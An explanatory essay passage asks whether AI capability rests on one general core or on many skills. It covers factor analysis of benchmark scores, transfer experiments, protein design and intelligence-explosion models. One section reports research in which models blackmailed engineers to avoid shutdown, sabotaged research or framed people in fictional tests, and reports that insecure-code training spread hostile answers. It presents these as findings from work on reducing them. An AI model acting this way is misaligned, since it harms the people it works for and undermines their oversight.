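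Small networks sometimes find a general method. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Such a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new problems suddenly rises, which researchers call grokking. A general method based on trigonometry has been forming gradually inside the network, and accuracy jumps once that method replaces the memorised answers. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar gradual build-up before a sudden improvement in networks that hadn't memorised anything first. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the detailed results on grokking apply to training large language models.

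Language models do have some shared mechanisms. The best known is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts whatever came next. If a document contains A B C and later A B, an induction head makes C more likely, whatever A, B and C are. In the models that Barez and colleagues describe, these heads formed early, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models suddenly became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, while the overall loss had only a small bump.

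There is good evidence that the heads caused much of this improvement. One-layer models normally can't form them. When researchers changed the design to allow it, these models gained an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never developed, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual. One mechanism therefore brought a broad improvement over a short stretch of training. However, an induction head does a very simple job, and it doesn't make a model competent at science or business. A sharp change also doesn't always mean that one part arrived suddenly. In other controlled experiments, many heads developed this behaviour gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the whole model.

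Whether a network reuses the same parts across skills may depend on how often each skill comes up in training. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of puzzles in which one puzzle's answer was an ingredient of the other's. When the harder puzzles came up 1.1 times as often as the easier ones, the networks learned the easier ones first and seemed to build on them. When the same harder puzzles came up five times as often as the easier ones, the networks learned most of the harder ones first, apparently through direct shortcuts that didn't use the easier ones. If language models behave similarly, one model could have shared mechanisms in some fields and separate shortcuts in others, depending on how often its training text spells out the basic steps.

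## Whether one general factor explains scores across tasks

Researchers can also look for a shared mechanism by comparing the test scores of many models. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming and science too, as one would expect if the mechanism worked better in some models than in others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and they still disagree about what causes it.

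### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose that five models take three tests and get these scores out of 100.

| Model | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 40 |

The models rank in a similar order on every test, but no two tests give exactly the same order. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight-line relation. It is negative if one score falls as the other rises. Here maths correlates at 0.8 with both coding and history, and coding and history correlate at 0.7.

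To summarise the table, a statistician puts all three tests on the same scale and finds the weighted total that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This total, called the first principal component, accounts for about 84% of the variance, or spread, in the example's scores. With three unrelated tests and many models, it would account for only about a third.

If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

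(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Each test has a variance of 1 after rescaling, so the total variance is *n*. The component is the sum of the scores divided by √*n*. Its variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where the 1 comes from the tests' own variances and the rest comes from the correlations between them.

Factor analysis is a closely related method that counts only the variance that tests share, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable. A general factor is a single dimension, found by either method, that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

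Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests. Spearman thought *g* reflected a kind of mental energy. But *g* only summarises the correlations, and would be the same whether they had one cause or many.

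### Many causes that look like one

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Godfrey Thomson (1916) argued that Spearman's evidence was equally consistent with the presence or absence of general ability. He used dice to imitate factors shared by only some tests, and showed that such factors could produce the orderly pattern of correlations Spearman had relied on. *A gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, explains how Thomson later simplified this into a theory in which each test samples from a large pool of small elements.

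The simplified theory needs very little mathematics. Suppose that a mind has *N* independent elements, and people differ by the same amount on each. Every test draws on a random fraction *p* of the elements, and a person's score is their total. Each test then uses about *pN* elements, and any two tests have about *p*²*N* in common. The correlation is the shared part divided by the whole:

*p*²*N* / *pN* = *p*

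With 1,000 elements and *p* = 0.4, each test uses about 400 elements, any two tests share about 160, and their correlation is 160/400, or 0.4. For ten tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10 = 46% of the variance. That is well within the human range, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise three main objections to Thomson's theory in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. Some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, though they should draw on few elements. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate more strongly than tests that seem nearly identical, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards. And brain damage sometimes harms one ability while sparing the others. These are good reasons to doubt that sampling fully explains people's scores. But sampling is hard to avoid because, as *Network Models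 for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out, it seems impossible to write a test that measures exactly one thing. An AI that takes a history test, for example, also has to read English and answer in the right format.

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, which they called mutualism. They imagined measuring the water quality, plants and animals of many small lakes, and finding that lakes that did well on one measure did well on the rest. The parts of a lake can help each other, which could explain this pattern without a general factor like mental energy. Children's skills may also help each other. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn let the child use memory more efficiently.

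In their model, a skill *x*ᵢ grows at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth, *K*ᵢ is the level the skill would reach without help, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much skill *j* helps skill *i*. The sum covers all the other skills. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each skill ends at its own limit plus the help it gets. Suppose that memory and strategy each have a limit of 10 and help each other with a weight of 0.5. Both settle at 20. If another child has a memory limit of 13, memory settles at 24 and strategy at 22. The second child is better at strategy only because of a better memory.

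With more skills, even weak help produces a strong general factor. If each of ten skills helps every other with a weight of 0.07, and their limits vary independently and equally between children, the first component takes about 48% of the variance. At a weight of 0.1 it takes 93%. If the limits average 10, the average skill also rises from about 27 to 100. So a modest increase in how much skills help each other could look like an integration threshold, although the model has no central mechanism. (At slightly higher weights the skills would grow without limit, which van der Maas and colleagues exclude as unrealistic.)

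### A dominant factor in AI

A general factor usually explains more of the variance in AI scores than in people's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 language models on ten tests. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of the tests, since many of them seem to measure the same thing.

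There is much less evidence on how the factor has changed over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of the main tests, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer left out the science test and grouped the models by release date, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the following six months, and 64% for later ones. Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies at first all built larger models in much the same way, and later specialised in areas such as long chains of reasoning and tool use.

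These periods contain eight, seven and four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each test, which destroys any real relation between tests, and recalculated the first component. With seven models, the shuffled scores still gave a share of 64% or more about one time in 20. A share of 64% from four models could therefore easily be chance, and Krakauer accepts that the last period is too small to test. Some of the tests had also become easy. If every model scores between 90% and 95%, luck and faulty questions explain much of the remaining difference, and correlations would fall even if one core had produced all the answers.

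Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-test scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off between kinds of ability. But much of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The five tests have almost equal weights in it, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average. The remaining scores for each model must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The remaining positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school mathematics and programming (0.53) are more informative. There may be two smaller groups of abilities under the general factor, though Krakauer's checks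 don't confirm a second factor in any period large enough to test.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a larger sample and set out the hypotheses before doing the analysis. The sample was the 96 model configurations on a public leaderboard in July 2026 that had scores on all twelve tests Zhu chose. (A configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low effort.) Four of the tests were economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require several steps and tools. The usual rules for choosing the number of factors supported only one, and the economic tests didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu also extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the variance the tests shared.

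Zhu then tried to predict each economic score from the other eleven tests. Their simple average explained about 77% of the variation, and three factors explained about 81%. If only one common cause connected the tests, the extra factors shouldn't have helped. However, the improvement is small and appeared only with linear methods, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the single average did better. The eleven tests also sometimes included one much like the test being predicted, since two of the twelve consist of command-line tasks. Zhu notes that withholding all four economic tests at once would be a stricter check.

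Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach and assumed from the start that one number describes each model. In their formula, a model with capability *C* scores

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *α* determines how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 tests, using about 1,300 scores. For tests with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. They don't present this as proof that capability is a single thing, and they agree that one number can't describe it fully.

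The formula's errors differ by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted with images. Ho and colleagues also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found a second component that Burnham called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Companies seem to give their models different strengths, but these differences are small compared with the overall gap between weak and strong models.

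### Newer, larger and better-prepared models

All these samples mix weak models with strong ones, and that can create a general factor by itself. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 30 on every test, while the other half are new and average 70. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and scores on different tests are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, any two tests correlate at 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8. With ten tests, the first component explains 82% of the variance across the whole sample, but only about 10% within either half.

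In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the general factor (*R*² = 0.505). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar result for model size among 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. The table shows the results after researchers adjusted the scores for date or size.

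| Study | Measure | Adjusted for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | First component's share of all variance | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | First factor's share of common variance | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Average correlation between tasks | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Zhu's drop is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33), although it was larger, at 24 points, when Zhu counted each model only once. Adjusting for date would also remove any steady improvement companies had made in a real general core. The adjusted scores show only whether a model that beats the usual standard for its release date on one test also does so on others. Among Krakauer's 19 models, this was true for all ten pairs of tests, with an average correlation of 0.71.

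Differences in model size can produce a general factor even when skills are separate. Suppose that models learn skills in a fixed order and larger models learn more of them, as in the simplest theory from Michaud and colleagues. Suppose also that one test needs only the odd-numbered skills and another only the even-numbered ones. A model with 100 skills has 50 for each test, and a model with 1,000 has 500 for each. Scores on the two tests then correlate almost perfectly across models, although the tests share no skills and no skill helps any other.

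The factor's apparent dominance also depends on how researchers scale the scores. Kearns converted them to account for how scores level off near the bottom and top of a test, and added model size to the analysis. The dominant factor then split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The conversion seems to explain most of this change, because leaving out model size after the conversion gave almost the same split. Kearns, however, presents the combined model as a way to remove a factor that mostly reflected model size. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to about 92%.

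Shared training data is another likely cause. A larger or better-chosen collection of text can improve a model's physics, law and cookery at once, without any one mechanism behind all three. Many models are also closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on the leaderboard that Kearns used and, like Kearns, found a strong general factor closely tied to model size. But many of the entries were modified or merged versions of a few original models, so they provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separately trained models would.

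Finally, AI companies know the famous tests and prepare their models for them. A rich company can prepare for all of them and a poor one for hardly any, so scores on otherwise unrelated tests will tend to rise together. Such tuning can also make scores diverge. Hardy and colleagues identified a part of instruction-following that the general factor didn't explain and that depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned a model and hardly at all on its size. Some of the same tuning went with worse results on a test of informal reasoning.

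### What each side can claim

People who expect a core can fairly point out that AI scores are too strongly correlated for the simplest version of Thomson's theory. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 across eight tests. On that version, two tests would have to share, on average, about 82% of their elements, which is hard to believe of programming and common-sense puzzles. Something makes the scores rise together, and the adjustments for date and size haven't removed the correlation.

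But high scores across tasks may have a common cause outside the model, such as computing power, training data or money. Similarly, a car company with more money may build cars with better brakes, engines and seats, so these qualities would correlate across brands even though no single part makes the others better. In a 2024 study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac also found a strong general factor, but they thought "achievement" described it better than "intelligence", according to Krakauer.

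People who hold the piecemeal view can therefore accept the general factor and still point to what it leaves out, such as the distinctive strengths of Claude models and the effects of tuning on instruction-following. These differences, like the jagged profiles of individual models, are real but fairly small in the standard tests. Krakauer goes further and compares recent models to Minsky's society of mind. That may be right, but a decline measured partly on four models is weak evidence for it.

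Factor analysis describes how models differ, so it can't detect anything they all have equally. If every model in a sample had the same general core and differed only in what it had learned, the core would not appear as a factor. The strength of a general factor therefore doesn't establish whether models share a core. Training a model in one skill and measuring whether its other skills improve would give more direct evidence.

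## Whether training in one skill improves others

To test transfer, researchers train one model further in a single skill and compare its scores in other skills before and after. The model's size, release date and original training text stay the same, so they can't explain any change. A table of scores from many different models can't rule out these explanations, because the models can differ in all three.

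Thomson's theory links the correlation between two tests to how much training for one should improve the other. In this theory, two tests correlate at *p* because each draws on a random share *p* of a mind's elements. If training improves every element that a maths test uses by the same amount, a coding test should gain *p* times as much as the maths test. Krakauer's average correlation of 0.82 would then mean that training which adds 10 points in maths also adds about 8 in coding, if both tests have the same spread. If coding rose by only 2 points, either the training missed the elements that the tests share, or most of the correlation had another cause, such as companies improving many separate skills at once.

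### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when the new task closely resembles the one a person practised, and far when the two have little in common. A shop agent that gets better at refunds for coats by practising refunds for shoes shows near transfer, while getting better at bargaining with suppliers as well would be much farther transfer. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved less at judging other sizes and shapes. Thorndike concluded that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share the same elements. His conclusion is close to the piecemeal view, but it still predicts some transfer, because most tasks have something in common. Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars also relies on shared elements.

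In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished having a skill from acquiring skills efficiently. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so he thinks skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and limited experience into skill at new tasks.

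Suppose two models can both fill in customs forms correctly 80% of the time, but one needed 50 examples to learn this and the other needed 50,000. They are equally good at the task, but the first is much better at learning it. A transfer experiment can miss this difference. Training in maths might leave a model's score on customs forms at 20% but halve the number of examples it then needs to learn the task. Most experiments only test the model on the second skill. To detect this kind of improvement, researchers would also have to teach the model that skill and count the examples it needs.

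### Training only in mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at maths had not improved similarly in other areas. Because these models differed in many respects, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model not yet trained to act as an assistant, on the same maths problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and, through reinforcement learning, got a reward when the final answer was correct.

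| Test (% correct) | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

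Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table, although the model had practised only maths. Imitation made the model almost as good at maths, but worse on four of the other six tests.

The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming after reinforcement learning look like real transfer. The gain in planning is weaker evidence of it. The original model scored 10.7% on the planning test, well below what guessing should score on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It probably failed to put many of its answers in a usable form, and almost any training that fixed this would have raised the score. The results of a third copy, which was trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning, support this explanation. Its score in competition maths rose only from 13% to 16%, but its planning score rose to 69.3%, the highest of all.

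The planning test distorts the study's main measure, the Transferability Index. The index is the average gain on the other tasks divided by the average gain in maths, multiplied by 100, with each gain measured as a share of the original score. The third copy's index for other kinds of reasoning is 742, which means its average relative gain on those tasks was about seven times its gain in maths. That high figure comes entirely from planning, and the copy got worse at programming and medical questions. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, leaving out planning reduces the index from about 80 to 15.

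In percentage points, that copy gained an average of 26 on four maths tests and about 10 on science, programming and medical questions, or 36% as much. So the apparent transfer depends heavily on the scale. But both 15% and 36% are far below the 82% that the simplest version of Thomson's theory would predict from Krakauer's correlations. The comparison is rough because it relies on a single model and on tests with different spreads. If it is even roughly right, much of the general factor in AI scores comes from what developers put into their models, and less from one skill supporting another.

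Reinforcement learning may have transferred better because it strengthens what the model already does, while imitation pulls the model towards another model's writing. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices much less than imitation did. The words it did affect included "But" and "So", which connect the steps of an argument in any subject. Their measure of changes inside the network is less convincing. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in conversation, the internal change was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after imitation of long solutions (38.2), even though the copy trained by reinforcement learning had improved at these tasks and the copy trained by imitation had become much worse.

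### Six kinds of reasoning

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared more fields. They trained models of two sizes from the older Qwen2.5 family on 3,000 problems from one field at a time, then tested them in all six. The fields were maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do without running it). They continued each run until scores stopped rising, to give the models time to learn how to present an answer, so that gains from this wouldn't be mistaken for better reasoning.

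The models got better at maths, programming and science when they trained in other fields, but they got better at logic, simulation and tables mainly when they trained in those fields. Cheng and colleagues think this is because Qwen2.5 had already been trained on a great deal of maths, code and science. Practice in another field can then bring out knowledge the model already has, whereas in a less familiar field it has to learn something new. This explanation is plausible, but some of the less familiar tests were also among the hardest. Even within maths and programming, training in other fields raised scores much more on easy tests than on hard ones.

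Letting a model try a problem many times helps to separate new skill from old skill that it rarely used. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 50%. With 64 attempts, the untrained model would still solve it at least once about 96% of the time, so training has mostly made a rare success common. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in competition maths, where the untrained version of their smaller model caught up with the trained version at 64 attempts. It didn't catch up on "zebra puzzles", which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. For the larger model, the trained version stayed ahead on both tests. They warn that such results also depend on how randomly the models choose their words.

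The zebra puzzles also provide the clearest example of a skill failing to transfer. A 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained mainly on maths scored 47.5% on a maths competition but only 0.5% on the puzzles. Cheng and colleagues trained the same original model on all six fields, and it scored 34.9% on the competition and 45.2% on the puzzles. Both tests seem to people to require careful deduction, but skill at the maths hardly helped with the puzzles.

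Training in one skill can even make others worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on harder maths problems instead of a mixture, its score on competition maths rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on a fairly easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Training on all six fields together worked about as well in each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. This doesn't mean that broad training created a general ability to reason. On two tests outside the six fields, the smaller broadly trained model did slightly worse than a competing model trained mostly on science and maths. The larger one did better than competing models on both tests, though by only 0.2 points on following instructions.

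The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Science and programming, which improved in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, are among the fields that Cheng and colleagues found easy to improve by training in other fields. Tests with different names can also rely on the same abilities. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) identified the parameters in a model that mattered most for each of ten abilities. For one ability at a time, they set about 1% of the parameters in certain layers to zero and measured how much of its advantage over guessing the model lost. If guessing scores 25% and a model's score falls from 80% to 58%, for example, it has lost 22 of its 55 points above guessing, or 40%. Every test drew on several abilities. A well-known test of school maths depended most on recalling facts and understanding how things in a text are related, and only moderately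 on reasoning about quantities. So training in reading might improve a "maths" score a good deal, and training in arithmetic might improve it less than the test's name suggests.

### Agents in unfamiliar settings

Unlike a maths problem, which usually states everything needed to solve it, an agent's task requires the agent to find out what matters as it works. Researchers know less about transfer between such tasks. In earlier studies of transfer, researchers trained models in one field without letting them use tools, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025). *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested agents in settings similar to their training.

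*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares training environments and finds that agents do better in unfamiliar ones when training shows them more information at each step and requires more planning. As a direct test, the researchers added small amounts of irrelevant material to what agents saw during training, and performance in other domains consistently improved. For example, a shop agent trained on a bare list of prices might learn to copy the third number. If the list also contained adverts and old messages, the agent would have to learn to look for the price, which is useful in any shop.

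How far a skill transfers depends partly on how the model learned it. A skill may fail to transfer because the training was too narrow, so a general core could still exist. If better training makes the skill transfer, that doesn't prove there is a core, because the model may have learned one more useful skill, such as ignoring distractions.

### General models and specialists

If abilities transfer well, a general model should eventually do specialised work without special training. Protein design is a demanding test of this because researchers have built models just for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general models designing protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

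OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 small proteins that GPT-6.2 had helped design to attach to one of five targets, and 35 of them (10.9%) did. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2, a general model, designed the three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%.

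The two rates come from separate experiments, so they don't measure the specialist's lead precisely. Targets also vary a lot in difficulty. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were against one target and one was against another. If OpenAI had divided its designs equally among the targets, the success rates for these two would have been about 28% and 1.6%.

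Computer tests allow a closer comparison. In one, a model has to design a protein around a fragment with a fixed shape. RFdiffusion succeeded 27.8% of the time and GPT-6.2 did slightly worse, but a newer internal OpenAI model reached 43.7%. In predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93%, while a specialised model scored 50%. OpenAI acknowledged that memorised answers may have helped on some of the tests.

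Specialised models are still the best at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which OpenAI's general models do poorly. They are also useful for judging other models' designs: Anthropic found that combining scores from two specialised structure-prediction models gave the best available filter for new proteins of this kind. So a general model may propose a design while a specialised one is used to judge whether it is worth making, which is close to the division of labour that Drexler expected.

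GPT-6's work on proteins suggests that it used skills from other fields. For one target, it proposed two ways that the proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. OpenAI's results don't measure transfer directly, because nobody trained a version of the model without papers on proteins for comparison. A believer in a core would see the same reasoning at work in software and biology, while Hanson could see a model that had learned programming, chemistry and biology separately and then combined them.

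Companies still find it worthwhile to specialise their general models. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a series of models for life-science research that combines the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5 with greater ability in fields such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. The general coding skill evidently carried over to the new series, but it didn't give the models all the ability in chemistry that customers wanted.

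### Whether good behaviour transfers

Developers also want dispositions to transfer. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way, such as telling the truth when a lie would be easier. It differs from an ability, since a model may know how to blackmail someone but never do it.

Anthropic had found that its models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

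| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the least like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the model only had to talk about it, while in the tests it could use tools to act. Yet training on the advice matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did best on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The quality of the reasoning evidently mattered more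 than how closely the training resembled the tests.

Training on scenarios close to the test carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial scenarios of this kind, almost never used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also made ordinary safety training transfer better by adding descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. Irrelevant material similarly helped agents in unfamiliar settings. In both cases, variety may have stopped the model from tying what it learned to one kind of situation.

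Training on one task can also spread bad dispositions to others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned to act like the sort of character who would secretly write bad code, even when the task wasn't coding.

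The documents a model was trained on earlier also affect how its later training generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values. A model trained on examples of politeness could learn to respect people or merely to please them, and the earlier documents may determine which.

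Less ambitious kinds of transfer already work fairly well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is useful, but it is fairly near transfer, because a method developed to reduce deception on one test was still reducing deception on the other.

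In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models at the company, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues had found methods that generalise well on their tests. Both can be right, because a method that generalises well in one set of experiments may not work in all the situations a deployed model encounters.

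Even very wide transfer of a disposition would be weak evidence for a core of competence. Language models are trained on many descriptions of people and fictional characters, from which they learn which traits tend to go together. Training a model to act a little more like an honest adviser may therefore also give it that character's other traits, without making it any better at physics or running a shop.

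### How much transfer each view can accept

People who hold the piecemeal view can accept a good deal of transfer, because separate tasks share reading, arithmetic and the habit of checking an answer, so practice at one should help with others. They can also accept that general models beat specialists, if those models learned the relevant material during training. They would have to change their minds if training in a few fields made a model much better at learning almost everything else. Suppose a model needed 10,000 examples to learn each of ten unfamiliar jobs. If training in maths and programming cut this to 9,000, a few shared skills would explain it. If it cut the number to 100 for all ten jobs, it would be hard to deny that one mechanism was responsible.

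People who expect a core can accept poor transfer of knowledge, because even an excellent learner has to learn the facts of a new field. They can also say that small models are too weak to test their view, which is reasonable for models as small as those of Huan and Cheng. But Soares expects good thinking learned on one difficult task to be useful on nearly all of them. That claim would be hard to defend if the most capable models, even with good information and varied training, still needed about as many examples for each new job as weaker ones did. This result would be less of a problem for Byrnes, who thinks language models lack the core anyway. For the same reason, he can't count their successes at transfer as evidence that the core exists.

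The maths experiments fall between these limits. Transfer was modest, and strongest in fields the models already knew. A simple list of unrelated skills can't explain the gains in science and programming, but a strong core should have done better than 0.5% on the zebra puzzles. Neither study measured how quickly its models could learn an entirely new job after training, which is where the two views differ most.

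## Why piecemeal progress can still be fast

Even if skills transfer only modestly, so that developers must add most of them separately, progress can still be fast if developers add them quickly. At ten a week, the 500 skills in the earlier shop example would take 50 weeks. If the new skills help the developers with their own work, so that the number they add grows by 10% every week, they need only 19 weeks. This speedup doesn't require any one skill to be especially important.

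A takeoff could therefore be rapid without a single key insight or a threshold at which separate skills combine into general ability. Drexler and Hanson have described how this might happen, although neither expects one AI system to get far ahead of everyone else.

### AI research without a self-improving AI

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress take months or less. Yudkowsky imagined this loop inside a single program that rewrote itself. Drexler sees it happening across the AI industry, and thinks automating research and development is "the most direct path" to an explosion. For example, one team might build a better model with the help of a tool that finds faults in training runs, and another team might use that model to write a better version of the tool.

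Drexler calls this kind of improvement "asymptotically recursive", apparently because the human share of the work can shrink towards zero without having to reach it. He also argues that people could guide and monitor the research from outside the central loop, so their oversight wouldn't have to slow it down.

A positive feedback loop isn't enough to produce an explosion. AI Impacts points out that such loops are common and very rarely move fast enough, or far enough, to dominate everything else. Hanson made a similar objection to Yudkowsky. So it matters how strong this loop is.

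### How strong the feedback has to be

Better AI adds to research effort, but each discovery also uses up one of the easier ideas, so progress speeds up only if the added effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

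Economists compare the two with a number called *r*. If each doubling of research effort brings *r* doublings of software efficiency (how much a given amount of computing power can achieve), progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use a standard model in which efficiency *A* grows at a rate proportional to

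*E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *E* is research effort, λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To keep *A* growing at a constant rate, *E*^λ must grow as fast as *A*^β, so each doubling of *E* yields *r* = λ/β doublings of *A*.

Once AI does all the research, doubling *A* also doubles *E*, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β (that is, if *r* is above 1). The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months.

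| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 1.6 months | about 10 days |

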